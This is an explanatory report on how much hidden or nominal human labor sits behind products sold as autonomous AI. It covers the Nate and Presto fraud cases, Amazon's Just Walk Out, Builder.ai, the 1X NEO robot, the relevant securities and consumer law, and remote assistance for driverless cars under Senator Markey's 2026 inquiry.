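# When claimed autonomy and actual human labor differ in deployed AI

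## What counts as autonomous, and how the human share is measured

Companies and public bodies that run automated systems can understate or overstate how much of the work people do. *Hidden human labor* is work by people that helps produce a system's output while the seller presents the system as working alone. *Nominal review* is human review that is officially in place but has little or no effect on the system's decisions.

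The shopping app Nate may be an example of hidden human labor. It offered to complete a purchase on any retail website after a single tap, supposedly using AI. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York (2025) alleged that contractors in a Philippine call center completed the purchases by hand and that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". No court had ruled on the charges at the time.

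In a hypothetical example of nominal review, an insurer's software recommends which claims to refuse, and company rules require an employee to confirm every refusal. The employee sees a list of reference numbers, selects all of them and clicks "confirm" without opening a file. Each customer then gets a letter saying that a person reviewed the claim.

Nate allegedly used more human work than it told its customers, and the insurer used less. Assessing either company requires establishing what a person did on a particular case before the result took effect.

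### When people do the work

People work on AI systems at three different times. Before a system is deployed, they produce and label its training data. Once it is deployed, they may work on a live case before its result takes effect, which is *runtime labor*. They may also check results that have already taken effect, usually to improve later versions.

*The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) makes a similar division, based on a survey of 908 French workers who do small online tasks and on interviews with workers and companies. It calls the three functions preparation, impersonation and verification. One preparation worker circled tomatoes in pictures of salads without knowing why. One verifier spent six months listening to short recordings of people talking to a voice assistant, and corrected the assistant's transcripts after the fact.

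Tubaro and colleagues draw one boundary differently from this report. They also count as verification the work of operators at Julie Desk, a French start-up whose software schedules meetings by email. This report counts that work as runtime labor because the operators approved every reply before it went out. Tubaro and colleagues note that verification and impersonation become hard to tell apart when people correct errors in real time. Asking whether the result had already taken effect when the person checked it removes most of the difficulty.

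Only runtime labor makes a claim of autonomous operation false, because the system depends on it while operating. If all the labelers stayed home tomorrow, the trained model would run as before. Without the people who check outputs afterwards, tomorrow's outputs would still go out, although quality might slip over the following months. Without the runtime workers, the outputs would be wrong or would not arrive. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) describes "smart" cameras in French shops that were supposed to alert guards to suspected shoplifting. Workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo, in Madagascar, did the detecting. Without them, the cameras would have kept filming, but the guards would have received no alerts.

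Human work that goes into building a product, such as labeling data, doesn't count against its autonomy. Nearly every machine-learning product depends on such work, so if it counted, almost nothing could be called autonomous. Labeling is often badly paid, and it is fair to criticize companies over pay and credit, but that is a separate question from autonomy. Human work done before or after the system runs can still make other claims false. A company that tells users nobody listens to their recordings is wrong if transcribers check them a week later.

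The distinction matters most where a company and its critics agree that people are involved but disagree about when. Amazon's "Just Walk Out" system uses cameras and sensors to charge shoppers without a checkout. *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025) recounts a 2024 report by the news site The Information that a team of roughly 1,000 people in India had to review about 70% of transactions in 2022. Amazon denied this and said the workers were doing ordinary labeling and annotation, which would make their work training labor. Settling the dispute requires knowing whether the shopper's charge waited for the reviewer, which neither the size of the team nor the number of transactions it reviewed can show. A correction made before the charge is runtime labor even if the company later trains a model on it.

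### The autonomy rate and its unit

The *autonomy rate* is the share of tasks that a system completes without runtime labor. For AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) defines a task completion rate "at k" as the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k human interventions each. Setting k to zero gives the autonomy rate. Removing the limit on k gives the share of tasks that the agent completes however many interventions they need, which is often higher. A task that the agent attempts alone and fails lowers both rates, but it would raise a cruder statistic, the share of tasks in which nobody intervened.

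Other fields measure the human share differently. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on AI agents for molecular science, divides the number of mandatory human approvals by the number of consequential decisions in a workflow. That ratio leaves out any help that isn't mandatory. *A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators* (2026), on field tests of robots for the Moon and planets, defines an autonomy ratio based on time. Each cycle consists of the time an operator spends on one interaction and the time the robot then stays productive alone, and the ratio is the robot's time alone as a share of the cycle. A robot that needs one minute of attention and then works alone for nineteen scores 0.95.

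The choice of unit can greatly change the measured human share. A hypothetical service uses software to book hotel rooms. It handles 1,000 bookings a day, each taking 20 minutes and involving 50 small decisions. In 400 of the bookings, the software reaches a page it cannot handle, and a person takes over for one minute and makes one decision.

| Unit counted | Total per day | With human work | Autonomy |
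|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 50,000 | 400 | 99.2% |
| Minutes | 20,000 | 400 | 98% |
| Bookings | 1,000 | 400 | 60% |

All three figures are correct. In general, if a fraction *p* of tasks needs one intervention of length *h*, and each task lasts *T*, the autonomy rate is 1 − *p* per task and 1 − *ph*/*T* per minute. Short interventions in long tasks therefore barely lower the per-minute rate.

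If the company adds a clerk who glances at every booking for five seconds before it goes through, the rate per minute barely moves, from 98% to about 97.6%, but the rate per booking drops to zero. Julie Desk worked much like this. Its founders, quoted by Tubaro and colleagues, said that the machine got 80% of the work right and people corrected the other 20%, but that an operator gave the final go-ahead on everything. Calling the service "80% automated" would therefore be false, although the figure reasonably describes the software's accuracy.

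Field data show the same spread. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots*, Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues (2025) sent four-legged robots to map forest plots in Finland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The robots navigated on their own for more than 90% of the mission time and more than 80% of the distance, but only 3 of the 16 missions (19%) were completed without an intervention. Operators intervened 67 times in a little under three hours. That count depends on the paper's rule of merging all commands within a ten-second window into one intervention. Most interventions were brief, under 20 seconds or under 5 meters of manual driving, and typically helped a robot that could not find a path.

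In 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise reported remote assistance both as a share of time and by distance driven. Remote assistance is advice from distant staff to a car that still does its own driving. According to Gizmodo, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the cars received it 2–4% of the time. The company then told CNBC that a session typically occurred every four to five miles. At that rate, a ten-mile ride would have included two or more sessions on average. If the sessions fell at random, only about one such ride in ten would have had none.

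The right unit depends on how the measurement will be used. A manager deciding how many operators to hire needs minutes. A customer who wants to know whether a stranger will see the booking needs the rate per task, as does anyone testing the claim "it works without human intervention". A percentage without a unit is nearly useless. None of these measures counts time spent watching. The forest robots had a safety operator ready to take over, so even a mission with no interventions was supervised.

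### Measuring the reviewer

The autonomy rate doesn't help with nominal review, because a person touches every case. Reviewers can instead be assessed by the *override rate*, which is the share of machine outputs they change or reject, and the *detection rate*, which is the share of wrong outputs they catch. The override rate is easy to get from a log, but measuring the detection rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. An override rate of 1% could come from a careful reviewer of an excellent machine or a careless reviewer of a poor one.

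People can be careless without being lazy. One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of this tendency, which the law describes as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names.

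Three further terms concern claims based on such work. The first, a *safety case*, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* now lists them among the methods for analyzing risks from general-purpose AI. A safety case can rest on the machine's own record or on the person who checks it, so either gap can weaken it.

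*AI washing* means making false or exaggerated claims about how a product uses AI or what that AI can do. Hidden human labor is only one form of it. The typology in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) includes services that involve people but are advertised as fully autonomous, and undisclosed manual review. It also includes old rule-based software relabeled as "AI-powered", which involves no hidden human labor.

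*Humanwashing* is the counterpart term for nominal review. It means citing a "human in the loop" to make a system look safe when that person has no evident effect. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) suggest asking whether the person acts during training or during live decisions, what effect the person has, and whether any work shows that effect. The first question helps catch the common mistake of treating people who correct a model's answers during training as oversight. They are part of a feedback loop, but it teaches the model and gives nobody oversight of the decisions it makes later.

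### Concealed operators, old and new

Hidden operators long predate computers. In the early 1770s Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited a robed chess-playing figure, the Mechanical Turk, and opened it up to show the clockwork inside. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* describes the human player who sat in a chamber beneath the board and worked by candlelight. Amazon later gave the same name to an online marketplace for small human tasks, which Jeff Bezos called "artificial artificial intelligence". Interface designers were also concealing operators for research by the 1980s. In a "Wizard of Oz" test, a participant uses what seems to be a working program while a hidden person supplies the responses, so designers can learn what users need before anyone writes the software. Scholars have since named several kinds of overlooked work. Mary Gray and Siddharth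 Suri use *ghost work* for the low-paid labor of labeling data, handling odd cases and fixing errors behind apparently seamless platforms. Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi use *heteromation* for arrangements in which technology needs human labor to yield value while devaluing that labor. *Fauxtomation* is human work presented as automated. Moradi and colleagues use *pseudo-automation* for shifting work from employees to unpaid customers, with supermarket self-checkout as the standard example.

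Most of these terms describe who does the work and how little credit or money they get for it, so they are less useful for judging a claim of autonomy. "Ghost work," for example, covers both the person who labels data and the person who fixes a live error. With self-checkout, everyone knows who is scanning the groceries.

### Prototype or deception

Tubaro and colleagues write in the 2025 study that human impersonation of AI is only occasionally malicious and can be a first step toward building a real system. Julie Desk's founders answered every scheduling request by hand for eight months to learn which patterns recurred, then had data scientists turn those patterns into code.

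An honest prototype differs from deception in who knows about the human operator and in what the others decide based on their false belief. In a Wizard of Oz test, the designers, who will spend money on the findings, know about the operator. The participant does not, but risks little and is normally told the truth afterwards. The Nate indictment alleges that the founder knew about the human labor and that the investors, who put in more than $40 million, did not.

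The same operation can be honest toward one audience and misleading toward another. According to Scientific American, Bloomberg reported in 2016 that human trainers at X.ai, which sold an automated assistant for scheduling meetings, were reviewing almost all inbound emails. An investor who knew this could account for the wages, but a customer who didn't know would not have realized that using the service meant letting strangers read private correspondence. As of May 2019, people placed up to a quarter of the calls for Google Duplex, an assistant that telephones restaurants to book tables, according to Tubaro and colleagues. Diners probably did not care who phoned, but anyone judging Google's speech technology by the number of tables booked would have been misled.

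Companies sometimes defend relying on human workers as a temporary measure until the software improves. That may well be their plan, and it can justify running the service with people in it, but it doesn't make claims about what the software does today any more accurate.

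## Products sold as automated while people did the work

### How a request reaches a person

In a product that uses both a model and human workers to handle live requests, the model usually tries each request first. It also scores how likely its answer is to be right, and the software compares that score with a cutoff set by the company, called a confidence threshold. Answers above the threshold go straight to the customer. If the score is too low or the model runs past a time limit, the request joins a queue, and a worker completes or corrects it. The worker's answer goes out through the same app, voice or email address that the model uses, so the customer can't tell whether the model or a person produced it.

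According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto's drive-through ordering product turned a customer's speech into text and displayed it to an agent in a place such as the Philippines or India. The agent entered the order, and software converted the confirmation into audio for the customer. Agents handled every order in the original version, but a later version could complete some orders without them.

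A worker also needs time, and the delay is easier to notice in some products than in others. A driver ordering at a drive-through speaker notices a pause of a few seconds. Someone who taps "buy" in a shopping app may put the phone away and never know how long the checkout took. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shoppers at Amazon's Just Walk Out stores get their receipts by email after they leave, which gives somebody time to look at the video first.

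The threshold is a business decision, and moving it changes how much of the work people do even if the model stays the same. Suppose an ordering system takes 1,000 orders. The model has high confidence in 300 of them and gets 2% of those wrong. It has medium confidence in 500 (10% wrong) and low confidence in 200 (40% wrong). Workers get 3% wrong in every group.

| Orders the machine finishes alone | Human share | Wrong orders | Accuracy |
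|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence only | 70% | 27 | 97.3% |
| High and medium confidence | 20% | 62 | 93.8% |
| All | 0% | 136 | 86.4% |

A company that advertises only its accuracy will look best when it uses the most people. One Presto executive wrote to another in January 2022 that with humans in the loop, "accuracy is not a major concern".

### Nate: people did nearly everything

Nate, the shopping app from the previous section, is the extreme case because its model allegedly completed almost no purchases, leaving workers to make them. Pitch materials described the app as "able to transact online without human intervention". In February 2020 an employee of an investment fund asked the founder, Albert Saniger, how often a human had to intervene. Saniger replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's customers, according to the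 civil complaint that the SEC (2025) filed alongside the criminal indictment.

Saniger's reply included two hedges that are easy to miss. He was looking at "the automation piece only" and assuming "a user base that fairly represents the entire world". Neither condition described the orders Nate was actually receiving, and the SEC alleges that workers completed virtually all of those by hand.

The figure of roughly zero seems to come from inside the company. Nate had a dashboard showing its automation rate, and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger restricted access to it and told employees the data was a "trade secret". In June 2021, the month Nate's second funding round closed, an employee confirmed to Saniger in a Slack message that the rate was "essentially zero". Neither the SEC nor the prosecutors cite an outside measurement, but an employee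 writing privately to the founder had little reason to understate the rate.

An employee of one investment fund made a successful test purchase. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's orders promptly. The test purchase did not show that the product was automated, because call center workers could have completed the order.

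From the fall of 2021, Nate completed a significant portion of orders without manual work, using scripted "bots" that could handle only the websites they had been prepared for. Its autonomy rate was no longer zero, but according to the SEC its claim about AI was still false, because the bots were not the technology its investors had paid for. In his own pitch deck, Saniger had dismissed such bots because they "crash every time the merchant adds a new product".

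*The First Real Test*, a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel from about June 2026, reports Saniger's public response to a June 2022 article in The Information that questioned Nate's use of AI. Saniger said the company used "humans-in-the-loop" only for payments risk, data labeling, training and completing purchases in certain "edge cases". His list mixes training labor with runtime labor. The term "edge cases" also implies that people rarely completed purchases, a claim the dashboard could have confirmed or refuted.

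Saniger pleaded not guilty and is free on a $250,000 bond. Pretrial motions were due in September 2026, and the court set a status conference for November 5. A verdict is therefore unlikely before 2027, and until there is one, the government's account of Nate remains an allegation. The investors' loss is less doubtful, since the SEC says Nate closed in January 2023 and returned nothing to its shareholders.

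### Presto: two meanings of "intervention"

Presto's figures were wrong in a subtler way. Between October 2022 and May 2023 the company stated in five filings that its product eliminated human order taking. It also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. Restaurant staff did stay out of that share of orders at some locations, but Presto was not counting its own off-site agents. The SEC's order allows the different figures to be lined up:

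| Share of orders without intervention | Who counted as intervening | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | Restaurant staff | Claimed to investors, January 2023 |
| 85% | Restaurant staff | Average for Presto's own technology, disclosed December 2023 |
| About 30% | Off-site agents | A few pilot sites, June to December 2023 |
| 0% | Off-site agents | Most sites, running the original version |

All these numbers came from Presto, which published the last three only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

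The press mostly reported the figure in the third row. A Bloomberg article of December 2023, reprinted by Central Maine, said that off-site agents helped with more than 70% of customer interactions. The figure came from a November filing, in which Presto had applied it to its product as a whole. On December 14 Presto corrected the filing to say that the 70% described only the pilot sites, and that agents worked on every order at the substantial majority of locations. The widely quoted figure, though embarrassing to Presto, had therefore understated the human work. In 2024 Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* still gave about 70% as the share of all Presto orders that had needed a person.

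In January 2023, one executive complained internally that the company was advertising its accuracy while "AI is doing NONE of the work". The complaint was slightly exaggerated, since software did the listening and talking. But a person entered each order, so the autonomy rate per order was zero.

Presto told Bloomberg that it had wanted investors to understand its costs, and that the off-site workers helped train the system and would be needed less over time. But Xavier Casanova, its chief executive at the time, told investors on an earnings call that "human agents will always play a role in ensuring order accuracy."

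The word "intervention" is still ambiguous. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* reports tests by mystery shoppers, who found that employees intervened in 3% of orders at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's. Unlike Presto's numbers, these tests are independent. But a shopper can't hear an agent typing in another country, so the tests give only a minimum for the human share. Nothing in them suggests that the Bojangles system uses hidden agents. That system comes from Hi Auto, which also supplied the technology in Presto's earliest units. Arc, a newer vendor, counts whether the AI finished the order without human help and whether the food matched the customer's request. According to Fortune (2026), Arc reports a success rate above 95%. Arc is measuring the right thing, but the figure is its own.

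### Just Walk Out: how much review, and of what

In mid-May 2022, the system in Amazon's checkout-free shops needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 20 to 50, according to a reporter for The Information quoted by Retail Insight Network. Scientific American says the source was an anonymous person who had worked on the technology. The figure counts reviews, so it is more precise than "70% of transactions" and means something slightly different.

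Seven hundred reviews per 1,000 sales would mean that people reviewed 70% of sales only if no sale was reviewed more than once. A full basket might need several reviews, one for each item that the cameras lost track of. If the reviewed sales needed two reviews each on average, people would have looked at 35% of sales. Either way, Amazon was missing its target by a factor of at least 14, because the target also counts reviews.

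An Amazon representative told Scientific American that the company employed "far fewer" people to annotate shopping data than reported, but that it could not disclose numbers. *Amazon denies 'Just Walk Out' tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* (Wooden, 2024) reports that the company also rejected the idea that 1,000 people in India were watching shoppers on camera. That popular version of the story was a stronger claim than the original, which concerned reviews of sales rather than live surveillance, so denying it does not address the 700 figure.

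Dilip Kumar, the Amazon vice president responsible for the technology, wrote in April 2024 that human reviewers are common in any AI system "that places a high value on accuracy". Amazon also said that month that staff validated a small minority of shopping visits in which the cameras could not determine what someone had taken. If so, the system had a threshold and a queue like the one described above. Amazon and The Information would then disagree mainly about how many visits fell below the threshold. They may also be describing different years. A system that needed 700 reviews in 2022 could have needed far fewer by 2024, but confirming this would require Amazon's own logs.

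In April 2024, Amazon decided to remove Just Walk Out from its Fresh grocery stores. This is weaker evidence than it seemed at the time that the system needed too much human labor. Retail Insight Network attributes the decision to labeling work that had become too labor-intensive for too little improvement, but the Amazon executive Tony Hoggett said that people buying many groceries want to see a running total, which the company's sensor-equipped shopping carts provide. Amazon also continued to license the system to other retailers, which suggests that the cost of reviewers had not made it unworkable in small shops.

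### Builder.ai: a story that outran its evidence

Builder.ai was a London company that sold custom-built apps. It promised to make ordering one as easy as ordering a pizza, and it named its AI assistant Natasha. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal, citing documents and current and former staff, reported that the company, then called Engineer.ai, was exaggerating its AI and that human engineers did most of the work. The company itself called its product "human-assisted AI".

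After Builder.ai entered insolvency in May 2025, a claim spread on social media and then through news sites that Natasha, the company's AI, had really been 700 engineers in India. Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, spoke to former engineers at the company and concluded in June 2025 that the claim was false. They said one team had built a real code generator on top of commercial language models, while a much larger number of developers, many hired through outside firms, worked on customers' apps in the ordinary way.

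The former engineers' account is more plausible, though they may want to defend their own work. A language model returns pages of code in seconds, which a person typing could not imitate. The engineers' account is also compatible with the Journal's article. In 2019 no language model could write a usable app, so a company that said it built apps largely by machine was making a big claim. By 2024 this was partly achievable.

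Neither account contains an autonomy rate, so they don't show how much of a typical app people wrote. It is also unclear how far the labor was hidden. A customer could reasonably have taken "human-assisted" to mean that people did a tenth of the work or nine-tenths. The company's downfall had more to do with its financial accounts. Bloomberg and the Financial Times reported that it had cut its figure for 2024 revenue from about $220 million to about $55 million.

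### Why companies do it, and why the workers stay

Hidden workers let a company sell a product before the software is ready. Presto, for example, was under pressure to do this. In 2021 it earned most of its revenue from tablets that let diners pay at the table, and it was preparing to go public as an AI company with no voice system of its own ready to deploy. It licensed Hi Auto's technology, began building its own in early 2022, and by that September was installing units that could not take an order without a human agent. That same month, it received a net $49.8 million from an investment deal tied to the merger that took it public.

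A second motive, often a genuine one, is to collect training data. Each order that an agent corrects gives the model an example to learn from, and a company with no customers has no such examples. A third motive is to raise money from investors. They pay much more for a business that runs on software and can expand cheaply than for one that needs a worker for every order, because the second kind has costs that grow with its sales. According to the complaint against Saniger, investors cared how "advanced and scalable" the technology was.

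Companies usually expect the workers to be temporary. One reason they tend to stay is that they are cheap compared with mistakes. Let *c* be the probability that the machine's answer is right, *e* the workers' error rate, *w* the cost of a worker's time on one request and *L* the cost of a mistake. Leaving the request to the machine costs (1 − *c*)*L* on average, and giving it to a worker costs *w* + *eL*. The worker is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

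*c* < 1 − *e* − *w*/*L*.

Suppose a wrong order costs a restaurant $10, workers err 3% of the time, and a worker's time costs 30 cents per order. Then any order that the machine has an estimated chance of less than 94% of getting right should go to a person. If the worker's time cost $1.50 per order, the cutoff would drop to 82%. Low wages therefore keep people in the system even after the model has become fairly good, and moving the work to a country with lower wages can raise the share of orders that people handle.

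Growth also makes it harder to reduce human labor. The model may improve at existing restaurants, but every new chain brings a new menu. Presto told Bloomberg that spending on human agents would keep rising as it expanded to more locations. In an SEC filing, it listed a failure to "optimize the number of human agents" among its business risks.

Human workers can slow the training of the software meant to replace them. Gee Lefevre, who became Presto's interim chief executive in 2024, argued in Restaurant Business that off-site agents stepped in too early, so the software rarely got to work through a difficult order and learn from it. Presto's next version, Pure AI, had no off-site agents. "We've changed its confidence intervals to let it go further down the road," Lefevre said, meaning that the company had lowered the level of confidence the software needed to continue with an order. Presto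 warned restaurants testing the system that it would probably do worse at first.

Lefevre said that Pure AI soon became "significantly" more efficient than the version with agents, but gave no numbers. Restaurant Dive asked Presto how it had made the software more autonomous and got no answer. The model may have improved, or Presto may have accepted more mistakes, as in the lower rows of the table above. Some of the labor also moved to restaurant employees, whom the restaurant was already paying and who helped when Pure AI got stuck. Two years later Presto said that its accuracy had gone up, but again declined to give Restaurant Business a figure.

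Temporary labor does sometimes end. Valyant AI, another drive-through vendor, told Bloomberg that it had stopped using off-site workers in 2023. But a promise to phase out workers means little without a target and a date. Amazon at least had a target, though the reported figures show it was far from meeting it.

### A robot sold with its operators disclosed

By contrast, when the robotics company 1X opened orders in October 2025 for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home, it told buyers that the robot could not yet do many chores by itself. For those, an owner could schedule a session in which a 1X employee would see through the robot's cameras and control it. The company said that owners would have to approve the sessions, and could put rooms off limits and have people blurred in the video. A Wall Street Journal columnist who tried NEO before the launch saw it act only under a person's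 control.

On that evidence, NEO's autonomy rate was no better than Nate's, and 1X wanted operators to collect training data, the same reason Presto gave. But a NEO buyer could decide whether to let a stranger look around the kitchen, and could take into account, when judging the price, that the robot was still being trained. Nate's customers had no such choice, even though contractors were entering their billing and shipping details.

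A disclosure such as "an operator may help" still omits how often the robot needs help. It is true of a robot that needs help once a month and of one that needs it for every dish, and a buyer would pay different amounts for the two.

### Which laws reach these claims

None of the enforcement actions relies on a rule against using human workers. The SEC found that Presto had violated Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which forbids obtaining money in a sale of securities through an untrue statement of an important fact or an omission that makes other statements misleading. Negligence is enough to violate this section, so the SEC didn't have to prove that anyone at Presto meant to deceive. As a public company, Presto also had a duty to file accurate reports and to keep internal procedures for checking them. The SEC found that it had no such procedures and that nobody was formally responsible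 for the accuracy of its filings.

Presto paid no fine. Perera (2025) describes the settlement as non-monetary in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*. The SEC noted that it had considered the company's financial condition and cooperation.

Nate was privately held, so the reporting duties did not apply, but the rules against fraud also cover private stock sales. The SEC's civil case against Saniger relies on all of Section 17(a) and on the main US prohibition of securities fraud, Section 10(b) of the Exchange Act and its Rule 10b-5. The SEC alleges that Saniger knew the claims were false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is harder to prove than negligence. The criminal charges are securities fraud and wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

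These laws apply whether or not the concealed help is human. Quinn Emanuel groups Nate with cases such as Theranos, the blood-testing company that promoted its own analyzer while running most of its samples on modified commercial machines. The SEC faulted Presto for hiding its reliance on both Hi Auto's software and human agents. The earlier AI cases against companies settled, so no court has tested how far this reasoning extends. Saniger's case would be the first to test it if it reaches trial.

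Users depend on consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business that deceives its customers, and in 2024 it announced five such cases under the name Operation AI Comply. The FTC charged DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", with failing to test whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. None of the five cases concerned hidden workers, and the complaint against DoNotPay was partly that it had not hired any attorneys.

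Hidden labor is easier to challenge under securities law. Founders make specific written claims to investors, often with percentages, and a regulator can check a figure such as "above 95%" against an internal log. It is also easy to show that the truth would have mattered. An analyst who covered Presto had thought "non-intervention" meant no human intervention at all, and told the SEC that the real meaning would have been important in rating the stock. Investors can also measure their losses in dollars and sue on their own. Quinn Emanuel cites a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from seven in 2023.

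A user's complaint is harder to frame. Under the FTC's approach, an omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their decisions. Someone who received the sneakers or burger they ordered would struggle to show that knowing about the worker would have changed their decision. The argument is stronger if the worker saw something private, such as a payment card or the inside of a home, or if the company had promised that nobody would look.

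Silence alone isn't securities fraud. Section 17(a)(2) covers omissions only where they make something else the company said misleading, so a founder who never mentions automation and takes no outside money could secretly staff a call center without violating it. A company can also disclose human labor to investors without telling users. When Presto finally described its agents in its filings, it presented their invisibility as an advantage, saying the human element was so well integrated that diners were unaware of it.

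## Remote staff behind driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars employ people who help the cars remotely. Unlike Nate and Presto, these companies say so, and Waymo and Zoox have published videos of the staff's tools. But none of the leading US companies will say how often its cars need help, so outsiders can't calculate an autonomy rate for them.

Much of what is publicly known about this work comes from letters that seven companies sent in February and March 2026 to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compared the remote staff of Aurora, a driverless-truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. At other companies, some remote staff do less than that and some do more.

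### From watching to driving

The least involved staff respond only to requests from cars. Amazon's Zoox said in its letter to Markey that its staff monitor the fleet but take no part in a trip until a car sends a request. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, said that its agents don't watch particular cars. They wait in a pool, and software assigns them requests.

Remote assistance begins when an agent answers a request. The agent may only have to check whether a car is empty or clean. In harder cases, the agent approves a plan the car's software has made or suggests a path around an obstacle, but the software still steers and brakes.

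In remote driving, a distant person controls the steering and speed directly. Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to say its staff may do this, and it called remote driving a last resort. An operator can take over only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla said this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Some of its cars have crashed while being driven remotely.

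Motional, another robotaxi developer, described how its cars get remote help. If a car encounters unfamiliar traffic controls in a pickup area, for example, it stops and sends a remote agent a request with a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blockage. The car's software checks the surroundings again before the car moves, and the car stays put if something is in the way. If the agent can't solve the problem, Motional may send a person to the car.

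Waymo's cars send requests earlier. According to Waymo, a car may request more context even when its software is confident that it can proceed, and the software keeps making driving decisions while it waits. It usually resolves the question before an agent answers. If an agent suggests a path, the software can use it, delay it or reject it. In one Waymo video, a car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.

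Sometimes the connection fails or the remote staff answer too slowly. The car is then supposed to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop. An Aurora truck, for example, would pull off the freeway.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, distinguished assistance from driving in a 2023 guide that Aurora and Waymo both cite. Under the guide, a remote assistant gives information or advice, and the vehicle alone determines how to act on it safely. Tesla's 10 mph takeover is clearly driving by that definition.

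One Waymo tool is harder to classify. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can use the tool to prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving and said that nobody had used the tool outside training. But the agent would decide when the car moves, and possibly in which direction, which is a good part of what a driver does.

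### What Markey asked, and what he learned

Senator Markey (2026) sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on February 3. In one, he asked how often remote sessions occur, per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them lead to human input that changes the car's plan. All seven companies refused to disclose how often staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), published on March 31.

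The companies avoided the question about frequency in different ways. Aurora wrote that it "varies". Tesla's letter skips the question, going from 1(b) to 1(d). Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing, but said that requests per mile had fallen "materially". May Mobility also claimed confidentiality, and added that its rate was changing quickly and that companies' numbers weren't comparable.

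May Mobility has a point that such figures can be hard to compare. Markey's letter cites a 2021 Reuters report in which an anonymous former Waymo operator described intervening around 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported only 21 "disengagements" in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The two figures may count different events, since a car that receives advice hasn't necessarily stopped driving itself. But the operator reportedly also used the word "disengage," and Markey found no explanation for the gap. Withholding the numbers doesn't solve this problem, but a shared definition would.

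Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. This shows that the software got better at going around things relative to its other problems, but it doesn't show how much less help the cars need. Out of 100 interactions in 2022, about 90 would have involved obstacles and 10 something else. The share would fall to 6% if those other 10 stayed constant and the total dropped to about 11, but also if the total stayed at 100 and the other kinds rose from 10 to 94.

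At a Senate hearing the day after Markey sent his letters, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of the company's agents work overseas. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. The other six companies use only US staff.

Waymo's agents in the Philippines must hold a Philippine driver's license, and Waymo trains them on local US road rules. Markey's office objects that a foreign license doesn't show knowledge of American traffic law. The only other agents it found without a US license were a few at Motional who have no license because of a physical disability. The objection matters most for questions that depend on the law, such as whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car in Austin illegally passed one after an agent gave it incorrect information. Markey's office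 did not know whether that agent had a US license.

The companies also reported different delays in the connection between car and agent:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centers | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

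A dash means that Markey's office published no figure. Aurora and Tesla gave it none at all.

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. At 30 mph a car covers about 13 feet in 300 milliseconds, which is a serious problem for someone trying to steer it. But another tenth of a second each way hardly affects an agent who needs several seconds to look at a scene and type a reply. Markey's office points out that Waymo's Philippine connection is slower than its American one, but this is a weak argument against using it for advice.

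Delay matters most at Tesla, the only company that allows remote driving, but Tesla gave no figure for its delay. Its speed cap reduces the risk, since a car at 10 mph travels only about four feet in 300 milliseconds.

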